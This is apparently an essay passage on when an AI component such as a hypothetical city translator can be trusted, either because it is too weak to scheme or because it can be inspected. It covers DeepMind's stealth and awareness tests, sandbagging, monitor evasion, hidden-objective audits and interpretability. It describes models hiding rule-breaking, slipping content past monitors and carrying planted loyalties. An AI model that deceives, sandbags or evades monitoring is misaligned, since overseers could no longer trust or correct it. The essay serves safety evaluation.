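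DeepMind's argument has two branches. One is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its circumstances and being able to use them. The other is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If $H$ stands for severe harm, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for awareness, the argument is

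$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The logic is valid, and it helps in practice that the conclusion still holds if the model turns out to have one of the two abilities. DeepMind justified requiring such a high level of stealth by arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need similar skill.

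To show that the model lacked these abilities, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test the model had to break a rule and then hide the evidence, and in another it had to get forbidden content past a monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. In most of the awareness tests, the model could finish its task only by noticing and changing a setting in its own environment that was blocking it.

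DeepMind acknowledged many of the argument's weaknesses. A model might need little stealth if it had another superhuman skill, such as writing code that reviewers can't follow. It might act faster than people can respond, or have more opportunities to do harm than an employee. The company might oversee its models less closely than its staff, especially if that saved money. The tests might be too hard or too narrow to predict what the model would do in real work, the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy, and the model might have been sandbagging. DeepMind still expected the argument to hold for the near future, by which it meant the model's immediate successors within four months. A claim about the next four months is easier to defend than one about AI in general, and several of these worries concern abilities that a later model might acquire.

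The reviewers praised DeepMind for this openness and for publishing the tests. Much as in the Bayesian example, they then asked how much more likely these results are if the claim is true than if it is false. They answered in words because any numbers would have been too subjective. They found "moderate" support for the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

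The two verdicts differ largely because of what the tests left out. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on the changed setting, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Each test lasted a single session, but a model in real use may learn about its situation gradually through memory, documents and tools. The reviewers also described a realistic deployment with eleven components, including human approvers, access rules and logs. DeepMind's tests mainly covered one component, the language model.

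Two of the five stealth tests counted slightly against DeepMind's claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected. The reviewers thought this test was more about persuasion than stealth, but a translator that talks to a mayor all day would have many chances to persuade.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also made three arguments of their own against relying on the case. They argued that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, but did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

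The reviewers also object that DeepMind acknowledged the model might be sandbagging but took no measures to rule it out. They argue that the tests, which record only what the model did, can't distinguish a model that failed to notice a setting from one that noticed it and left it alone. They add that systems capable of severe harm usually have to be shown to have failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish through testing from the outside alone. Even under ideal statistical conditions, it would take about three billion trials without a failure to support such a figure with 95% confidence.

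Another counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind relied on oversight to claim that only exceptional stealth would be enough, but it did not say who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. A model can produce more work than people can check, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers also get tired and learn to approve the output of a system that is usually right.

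The reviewers give two examples from business to show that severe harm doesn't require stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Each company had given someone access to a critical system, and its ordinary controls failed.

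These examples are strong evidence against the claim in DeepMind's diagram that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim in the text, which is about harm through scheming, because both were accidents. A saboteur might still need stealth to get a harmful change approved, but if a careless mistake can pass review, a deliberate change that looks like a mistake probably can too. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

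The remaining objection is that testing a product is never enough by itself. In aviation, cars, nuclear power and medical devices, safety engineers also examine how the manufacturer controls changes, who can stop a release, and whether staff can report problems without blame. Without such controls, a good result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the version installed a month later.

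How damaging the review is for DeepMind depends on what the case was for. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment decisions. They had little contact with the company, so it may have some of the missing material internally. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. Still, the moderate verdicts are probably the fairest guide to what the tests established, namely that in the spring of 2025 one of the leading models was bad at several kinds of covert behaviour on tasks its developer had designed.

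### Which models are still too weak

The same researchers led a follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in August 2026. The researchers imagine RobotCorp, a company that wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which work alongside people. They tried to use DeepMind's inability argument as a ready-made part of RobotCorp's safety case, as an engineer would use a supplier's data sheet.

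DeepMind's inability argument did not fit RobotCorp's case, because RobotCorp could tolerate losses of only up to $10 million, far below the $1 billion that the earlier review had used as its threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had also assumed its own internal oversight, and a customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's argument was really a control argument. They kept it in RobotCorp's case as supplementary support but relied mainly on controls, such as monitoring the code and withdrawing it if something went wrong. They expect to remove the inability branch from a future version of the case. They also changed the imaginary company's decision from using the agent to investing in better controls first.

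A city that buys its translator would be in RobotCorp's position. It would need an argument about the model itself that holds even in a planning office where nobody is watching very closely. Barrett and colleagues say a genuine inability case would be very useful to customers but will probably no longer be possible for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 when attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

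Their judgement continues a trend. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues described leading systems as on the verge of the reasoning that scheming requires, though only in a form that people could oversee with modest effort. By December 2025 Taylor and colleagues wrote that leading models already had many of the abilities needed for sandbagging, including some awareness of being tested and the ability to imitate a weaker system. Neither paper sets a size below which a model is safe, but the argument that a model is too weak to scheme is now most plausible for models well behind the leaders, because the initial estimate of their capability is low and fine-tuning can check it.

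Even for a small translator, the developers could not claim that it lacks every ability on the list. The reviewers of DeepMind's case observe that deception requires a theory of mind, a form of human modelling, and that developers are working to improve this ability because it makes their products more useful. The translator needs it too. Its developers would have to show that it lacks other abilities, such as planning over many steps or understanding its own situation, even though it is good at understanding people.

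## What each kind of trust covers and how each fails

If the developers can show this, the city has good reason to believe that the translator can't plan a deception, but it still doesn't know how often the translator misreads a request. A successful inspection would reveal many kinds of error, provided that someone had written down what counts as an error.

| | Trust from auditability | Trust from weakness |
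|---|---|---|
| Claim | The part meets its specification | The part cannot scheme |
| Evidence | Proofs, code review and tests against the specification | Failure on tests of the abilities that scheming requires |
| Honest mistakes | Covered if they break the specification | Not covered |
| Tampering by outsiders | Covered if the specification allows for it and the inspected version is the one running | Not covered |
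| When the part improves | Inspectors redo the work that the change affects and can regain full confidence | Confidence usually falls, even if the model fails the same tests again |
| When trust expires | When the part, its specification or something it relies on changes | When the model or its setup changes, or testers find better ways to draw out its abilities |
| Who else can check | Anyone with the code, the specification and the proof | Mainly people who can fine-tune the model |

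An inspector's claim about a part holds whatever might have caused a fault. If someone proves that the bus project's checker accepts only designs that meet the specification on file, the proof rules out both mistakes and sabotage by the checker's programmer. An inability argument rules out only one cause of bad behaviour. Suppose the translator writes 1,000 specifications, of which 30 are wrong through honest mistakes and two are wrong because an outsider planted misleading text in the documents it read. Even a perfect inability argument would not have ruled out any of these 32 errors. Weakness does not protect against tampering because the outsider supplies the plan, and a model with a backdoor only has to react to a trigger.

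A proof covers every input its assumptions allow, including those an attacker picks, while tests cover only the inputs testers tried. An inspector who relies only on tests of a component has this problem too, but a passed test at least shows that the component can do the task. An inability argument relies on the model failing tests, which it can do for reasons other than inability.

Improving a system tends to reduce trust from weakness but need not reduce trust from auditability. Once the seL4 developers had repaired their proof after a change, they could trust the new kernel as much as the old one. If the translator's developers train it to notice more of what residents leave unsaid, they have to repeat their tests. Even if it fails every strategy question again, the city should be somewhat less confident than before, because a more capable model starts out more likely to be able to scheme.

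An inability argument can also stop holding without any change to the model, if someone finds a better way to elicit its abilities. A new input can't invalidate a theorem, but it may exploit one of the theorem's assumptions, such as that the hardware works correctly.

Outsiders can check a published proof with fairly little effort, since a small program does most of the checking. To check an inability argument, a firm hired by the city would need permission to fine-tune the model, as well as a set of correct answers to train it on. The firm would then have to decide how low the model must score to count as unable.

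### What inspectors need in writing

Inspection works for powerful parts as well as weak ones. The seL4 kernel can override every other program on its machine, which is a large part of why a proof about it is useful. A short program that finds the quickest route between two stops will beat any human planner on a large street map, yet a student can follow the proof that it is correct. People were able to write specifications for both programs.

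An AI agent often has no such specification. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that its developer may have had no particular task in mind, so the user's request is the only statement of intent. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers manage code, saying that the work is done. A sensible policy lets the agent open that issue, write in its comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write comments, so the policy should change. Someone has to work out each new policy from the wording of the request, and by then the agent may already have read text from strangers.

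The mayor's requests are much vaguer than this. Inspectors could check that the translator's specifications are well formed, mention every area of the city and don't change the table of trips, because those requirements are easy to write down. They can't check a specification against what the mayor meant in the same way, because writing that down is the job the city wants the translator to do.

The two kinds of trust differ mainly in what they cover and what they require. Weakness can rule out scheming even when the job is vague, but only while the model remains bad at strategy, and it is no evidence that the model's work is accurate. Inspection can justify trust in a component of any ability, but only by checking it against a written specification. The translator's job is vague and demanding, so neither kind of trust suits it well.

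### Small models and weak models

Choosing a small model may not give designers both kinds of trust, because a small model isn't necessarily weak or easy to inspect. Ease of inspection depends on structure as well as size. A language model with a billion weights is small by current standards, but it has more than 100,000 weights for every line of code in the seL4 kernel. It also isn't divided into functions that an inspector could verify one at a time.

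Weakness depends on ability, which varies a lot between models of the same size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, far too many for anyone to inspect thoroughly. It is also weaker than many smaller models that came later. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that MiniCPM, a model with 2.4 billion parameters, performed at least as well as Mistral 7B, which had about three times as many and had come out only four months earlier.

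Xiao and colleagues measure this with a quantity that they call capability density:

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters a model has, and $\hat{N}$ is the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. A model with 2 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 4. Xiao and colleagues used five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming to compute the density of 29 openly available models. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. They acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

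The published version of the study covers 51 models and puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. Over a year, this comes to a factor of

$$2^{12/3.5} \approx 10.8$$

At that rate, a new model needs only about one-eleventh as many parameters to match one from a year earlier. For example, a new model with 7 billion parameters would match a year-old model with about 75 billion.

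### How fast the trend really is

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, studied a related trend, the fall in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given ability. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, and then modelled ability as

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is the computation used to train the model, $k$ is how much extra computation helps, and $b$ reflects the quality of the training methods. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. With an average $k$ of 0.168, the computation needed for a fixed ability falls each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. The estimate of $k$ comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and across those families the answer ranges from 1, which means no fall at all, to 50.

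Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. If computation falls sixfold in a year and developers cut parameters and text by the same factor, the model shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, which is much less than 10.8.

The definition of density probably explains part of the gap. The reference models in Xiao and colleagues' calculation are all trained on one trillion tokens (words or word fragments), so a developer can raise a small model's density just by training it on more text. Ho and colleagues' measure would count the extra computation against the model. How a model gained its abilities doesn't matter for trust from weakness, so density is the more relevant measure, even if it exaggerates how much training methods have improved.

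There is also evidence that methods for small training runs have improved slowly. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models to see how much each had contributed. Together the innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10, and they estimate that untested ones would add less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from changes that help more as training runs get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats past progress as favouring large runs, but suggests that developers facing a limit on computation might find ways to use small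 ones better.

The transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than any plausible translator would have, and the researchers focused on changes in network design. Their results are a good reason to doubt any precise rate, but they don't show that models of a few billion parameters have stopped improving.

Some abilities also fit into a small model better than others. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better training can pack more reasoning into the same number of parameters, but not more facts. Even if a model can narrow a university's founding date to 500 plausible years, it still needs about nine bits to store the exact year. Li tested this with up to 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts. Across 100 open models, newer ones scored no higher than older ones of the same size, within statistical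 error. If facts compressed as well as density suggests, scores would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month.

This is a preprint by a single researcher, but if it is right, it is bad for the city. Future small translators would reason better, which could make them better at strategy, but they would still lack local facts, such as which clinic moved across town last year. The city could give the translator documents with these facts, but the developers would then have to retest the translator with them, and the documents would give outsiders another place to plant misleading text.

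### When a size limit expires

These rates give a rough idea of how long a size limit would last. Suppose that today's models with 20 billion parameters still fail the strategy quiz and that the translator has 2 billion, a tenfold margin. If strategic ability follows the benchmark trend, a new model with 2 billion parameters will match today's 20-billion-parameter models after

$$3.5 \times \log_2 10 \approx 11.6 \text{ months}$$

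At the slower rate of 2.4 times a year, it would take about two years and seven months. The assumption about strategic ability could easily be wrong, because none of the five benchmarks behind the density figures tests whether a model can hide a goal.

The translator already installed in the planning office wouldn't become more capable unless someone changed it or its tools, but its replacement might have the same number of parameters and no safety margin. A rule of trusting any model with fewer than 2 billion parameters will therefore eventually become unsafe, even if everyone follows it. A rule that requires each new model to fail the strategy quiz would last longer, but it would probably exclude more small models every year.

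### When weak parts form a capable system

The translator understands people but, if the inability argument is right, can't plan many steps ahead. In use, it works with a solver that plans extremely well but has no models of people. Scheming against the city would take both abilities, but so far the developers have tested the translator only by itself.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes the smallest possible case of this kind. A rule produces a new ability once all of its ingredients are present. In the bus project, $u_1$ could be an understanding of people, $u_2$ long-range planning, and $f$ the ability to plan a deception, with the single rule that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce $f$. If $\text{cl}(A)$ is everything that a system can do when it starts with the abilities in $A$, then

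$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

Separate tests of the two parts would find that neither can reach $f$, and both results would be correct.

Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded ordinary tasks in which AI systems used several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed more than one earlier result at once. Such dependencies are evidently common, but the figure doesn't measure how often they are dangerous. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found experimentally that testing models one at a time does not show that they are safe in combination.

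*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) takes the idea much further and argues that general intelligence might first appear in a group of limited agents with complementary skills, much as a corporation can do things that none of its employees could do alone. The paper describes a possibility, and a translator with one solver is far simpler than such a group.

In practice, two parts of a system have to exchange information to combine their abilities, which helps the city. Spera's model also leaves this out, treating two abilities as combined as soon as both are in the system. A solver that can return only lists of area numbers can pass little of its planning ability to the translator. If it could return free text, or if the translator could ask it general questions, the city would be wiser to treat the pair as a single capable model. Inspection is useful here because engineers can specify what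 may pass between the two parts and verify the program that enforces those limits.

A system can also be insecure even if each of its parts passes inspection. A program has a security property called non-interference if changing its secret inputs changes nothing that an outsider can observe. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, show that two programs can each satisfy a widely used version of this property and still form an insecure system when they run side by side. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that joining parts without feedback preserves non-interference, and gave a special method for joining parts with feedback. The bus project has feedback because the translator may send the solver a revised specification after reading its design.

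For a property like this, engineers can sometimes prove when a combination is safe. Spera gives a way to calculate what a combination can do, but the method requires a list of every way abilities combine, and nobody has such a list for language models. To claim that the whole system is too weak to scheme, developers would have to test the translator and the solver together, and the solver is too capable for them to expect a reassuring result.

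### Using both kinds of trust together

Each kind of trust could make up for the other's failures in the city, but only to the extent that the two fail under different conditions. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about layers of protection in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, where they explain that extra layers would add nothing if all the layers had exactly the same weaknesses.

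Suppose 100 translators are capable of scheming, and the weakness tests and the inspection would each wrongly pass 10 of them. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, about one translator will pass both. If the inspection passes 8 of the same 10 that the tests passed, it adds very little, because it catches only 2 translators that the tests missed.

How closely the errors of the two checks are related depends on what the inspectors examine. If they examine the translator itself, mostly by watching how it behaves in tests, a model that can fake weakness may be able to fool them as well. Upgrading the translator would also undermine both checks at once, since a more capable model is usually larger and harder to understand. If the inspectors instead verify the checker, the gate and the channel to the solver, their errors will mostly come from faulty code or wrong assumptions about hardware,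 which have little to do with whether a language model did badly on a test by accident or on purpose.

The two kinds of trust are independent enough to combine when weakness is the reason to trust the model and inspection is the reason to trust the software around it. If the model turned out to be stronger than judged, the inspected software would still limit what the translator could do, though it would not stop a biased specification. The city has at most one layer of protection against honest mistakes, because weakness offers none and inspection catches only mistakes that break a written rule.

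## Inspecting a small language model

Someone inspecting the translator could check whether the planning office is running the approved weights, whether the model behaves well on tests, or whether people understand how it produces its answers. For the seL4 kernel, a proof connects these checks by deriving the kernel's behaviour from its code. Nobody can yet derive a language model's behaviour from its weights, so the city would have to make each check separately.

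Checking which weights are running is the easiest part. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that extends attestation to AI agents on a cloud company's machines. Omega fingerprints the model, the agent's program and any adapter (a small set of added weights that adjusts a model for a particular job), and combines the fingerprints into one signed identity. Bodea and colleagues treat every component as untrusted until Omega has measured it, then assume it behaves according to its measurement. That is reasonable for a verified kernel, but someone still has to find out what a language model's weights do.

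### A billion weights and 8,700 lines of C

If the translator has a billion weights, it has more than 100,000 for every line of C in seL4, and an inspector who looked at one weight per second without stopping would need almost 32 years to see them all. The main difficulty, though, is that a weight is a different kind of thing from a line of code.

A reader can usually work out what a line of code means from the line and the definitions it refers to. For example, an inspector can see the purpose of a line in the bus project's checker that compares a route's length with the maximum. A weight is a number such as 0.0137 that sets how strongly one quantity inside the model affects another. In an ordinary language model, nearly all the weights help to compute every word, whatever the subject. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that one weight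 can belong to many circuits (groups of connected parts that together carry out a task) and contribute something different to each.

The translator includes some ordinary code. The program that multiplies the weights in the right order can be a few hundred lines long, and engineers could verify it much as they verified the kernel. However, the proof would hold equally well for an excellent translator and for one with random weights, because the two differ only in their weights.

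### Tracing how a model reached an answer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms a model's weights implement. This is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers suspect this happens partly because a model has more concepts than neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons, an arrangement they call superposition.

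Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, deal with this by training a second network to imitate the model's neurons. Its units, called features, more often match a single concept. At each layer $\ell$ of the model, it computes

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

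The vector $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the model's internal state at that layer, and $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ gives how active each feature is. JumpReLU sets weak activations to zero. The vector $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ approximates the output of the model's own neurons, using features from that layer and all earlier ones. Training penalizes inaccurate approximations and large numbers of active features, so only about a hundred of up to 30 million features are active at each word or word fragment.

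Ameisen and colleagues then substitute the features for the neurons and run one particular prompt. Wherever the imitation differs from the original, they add a correction called an error node. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text the model draws on at each point. For that prompt, the substitute now gives exactly the original's output, and they can calculate how much a feature $s$ contributes to a later feature $t$:

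$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program keeps only the most influential parts. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph still explains about four-fifths of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

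Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the real one. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.

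They also found that when the model wrote rhyming couplets, features for possible rhymes were often active before the second line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Although planning a rhyme is very different from planning a deception, developers who argue that their translator can't plan without writing the plan down would want to look for mechanisms like this one.

### How much tracing explains

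No single figure measures how much of a model's behaviour the method explains. In a small 18-layer model, the best imitation, running without corrections, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But two networks can produce the same answer through different mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

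Anthropic says it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. Suppose a 50-word prompt takes three hours and the effort grows only in proportion to length. The mayor's request, with 5,000 words of supporting documents, would then take 300 hours, or about two months of one person's work, for a single specification.

Some of the gaps are where the translator is likely to go wrong. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they don't show why a model used one part of its input instead of another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the letter "B" back to the correct option but did not show how the model had picked that option. An inspector would have the same trouble finding out why the translator relied on the table of trips and ignored a letter from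 residents.

The graphs also show only active features by default. If the translator leaves out areas with no recorded hospital trips, the cause may be a feature that failed to activate, and the inspector would have to guess which one among millions. Lindsey and Ameisen's teams handled a similar problem by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. The city's inspector could do the same with two requests, but only after suspecting the omission.

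The explanations that the method does produce are also open to some doubt. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew. The imitation network could match the model's behaviour while replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's own neurons describe its computations about as sparsely as learned features do, so they traced circuits through the neurons instead. This avoids errors from an imitation network, though someone still has to interpret the neurons.

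### Models built to be read

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

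The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every part of the model outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One part detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part copies the type to the end of the text.

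Another circuit tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit led the researchers to a fault that their original tests had not revealed, which is what an inspector would hope for.

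However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. The city could perhaps accept the slower running. If an ordinary translator needed one second to write a specification, a sparse one on the same hardware would need between about two and 17 minutes, which hardly matters for a bus network that will take years to build. A bigger problem is that Gao and colleagues have found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, but a translator would probably have to be more capable than that to notice what a mayor forgot to mention. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even the existing sparse models remain uninterpreted.

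When Gao and colleagues made a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to read. This is another reason not to judge readability by the number of parameters. A small, dense translator could be harder to inspect than a much larger sparse one.

A readable circuit may also be a poor description of the model. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication that again found small circuits in sparse models, then compared them with the full models. In one task, a sentence mentioned two people and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The search for a circuit used only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The search often found such a circuit, which failed when both people had the same gender. The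 full model got 81% of those cases right, so it must have been doing something else. The search even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task that the model had never learned. The paper attributes these failures to the search procedure and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* is more encouraging. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

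### Harmless pieces that combine

An inspector who explains each weight separately could still miss deception, which depends on how a model's parts interact. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that no single neuron can be deceptive, so an inspector who checked neurons one by one would clear every model, including a deceptive one. The researcher therefore wants to break a model into pieces that are individually harmless and can't "conspire", for instance because each piece is simple and independent of the others.

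In the translator, one circuit might recognise the names of bus companies, another might distinguish practice requests from real ones, and another might rank routes. Each has an innocent use, but together they could favour one company whenever the request was real. Checking combinations quickly becomes impractical, because a model with 1,000 circuits has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The seL4 team could redesign their kernel to limit how its parts affected one another, but the interactions between a model's circuits arise in training without anyone planning them.

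### Searching for a planted objective

Inspectors can also look for a hidden objective without understanding the whole mechanism. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, tested how well people can do this. They trained a model to exploit invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. One invented flaw was a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only talk to the model did not.

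The successful teams could find strong clues by searching the training data, which included documents describing the invented flaws. A real inspector might lack this advantage, because an objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents, and a city that buys its translator may not get to see the training data.

Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

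| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many attempts to make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many varied openings that the model's replies had to continue | 51.6% |
| Chat, and records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

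Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best tools that only prompted it. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on the models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. This was partly because the agent used the evidence poorly. For a model that cheated on programming tests, an internal tool found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic coding questions.

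In one planted behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The city might fear something similar, such as a translator that favours one bus company. The agent rarely discovered the planted behaviour through chat. When it made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

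If 10% of translators had a hidden loyalty and an audit caught 58% of them without ever accusing an innocent one, a translator that passed would still have a 4.5% chance of having a hidden loyalty. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, which would leave the chance at about 8%. A real audit would also make false accusations. The experiment doesn't show how often, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, but Taylor and colleagues' blue team accused several innocent models in the sandbagging exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, though they also expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools.

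### How far proofs reach

Machine-checked reasoning about neural networks exists, but for much simpler networks and properties. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified properties of networks for a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and takes a few measurements as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One property limits a score the network may give when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Each neuron is either on or off, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations to consider, and the method rules out large groups of them at once.

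Later tools can handle larger networks that recognise images. They usually prove that small changes to a particular picture $x$ cannot change the network's answer:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

Here $x'$ is the altered picture and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. This property has no obvious counterpart for requests to the translator, because changing "everyone" to "anyone who asks" is a small edit that should change the specification.

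*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves minimum levels of accuracy for tiny transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. Understanding the models' mechanism made shorter proofs possible, but small unexplained errors accumulated and weakened the guarantee. These models are much closer to a translator in design than in size or task.

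Larger proofs might help the city less than one would expect. If engineers can write a requirement down, such as that every specification must mention each area of the city, checking each specification is far easier than proving that the model always meets the requirement. A proof would be most useful for showing that the specifications match what the mayor meant, but nobody can write that requirement down.

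ARC is looking for something between a proof and a test. It wants to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would fail, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Its researchers have a method for simple networks that estimates the average output

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\, f_\theta(x)$$

for random inputs $x$ and weights $\theta$, and does so more efficiently than running the network on samples. But its accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, and training gives weights a structure that random ones lack. The ARC researcher says that they don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to account for such structure.

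### Backdoors and poisoned data

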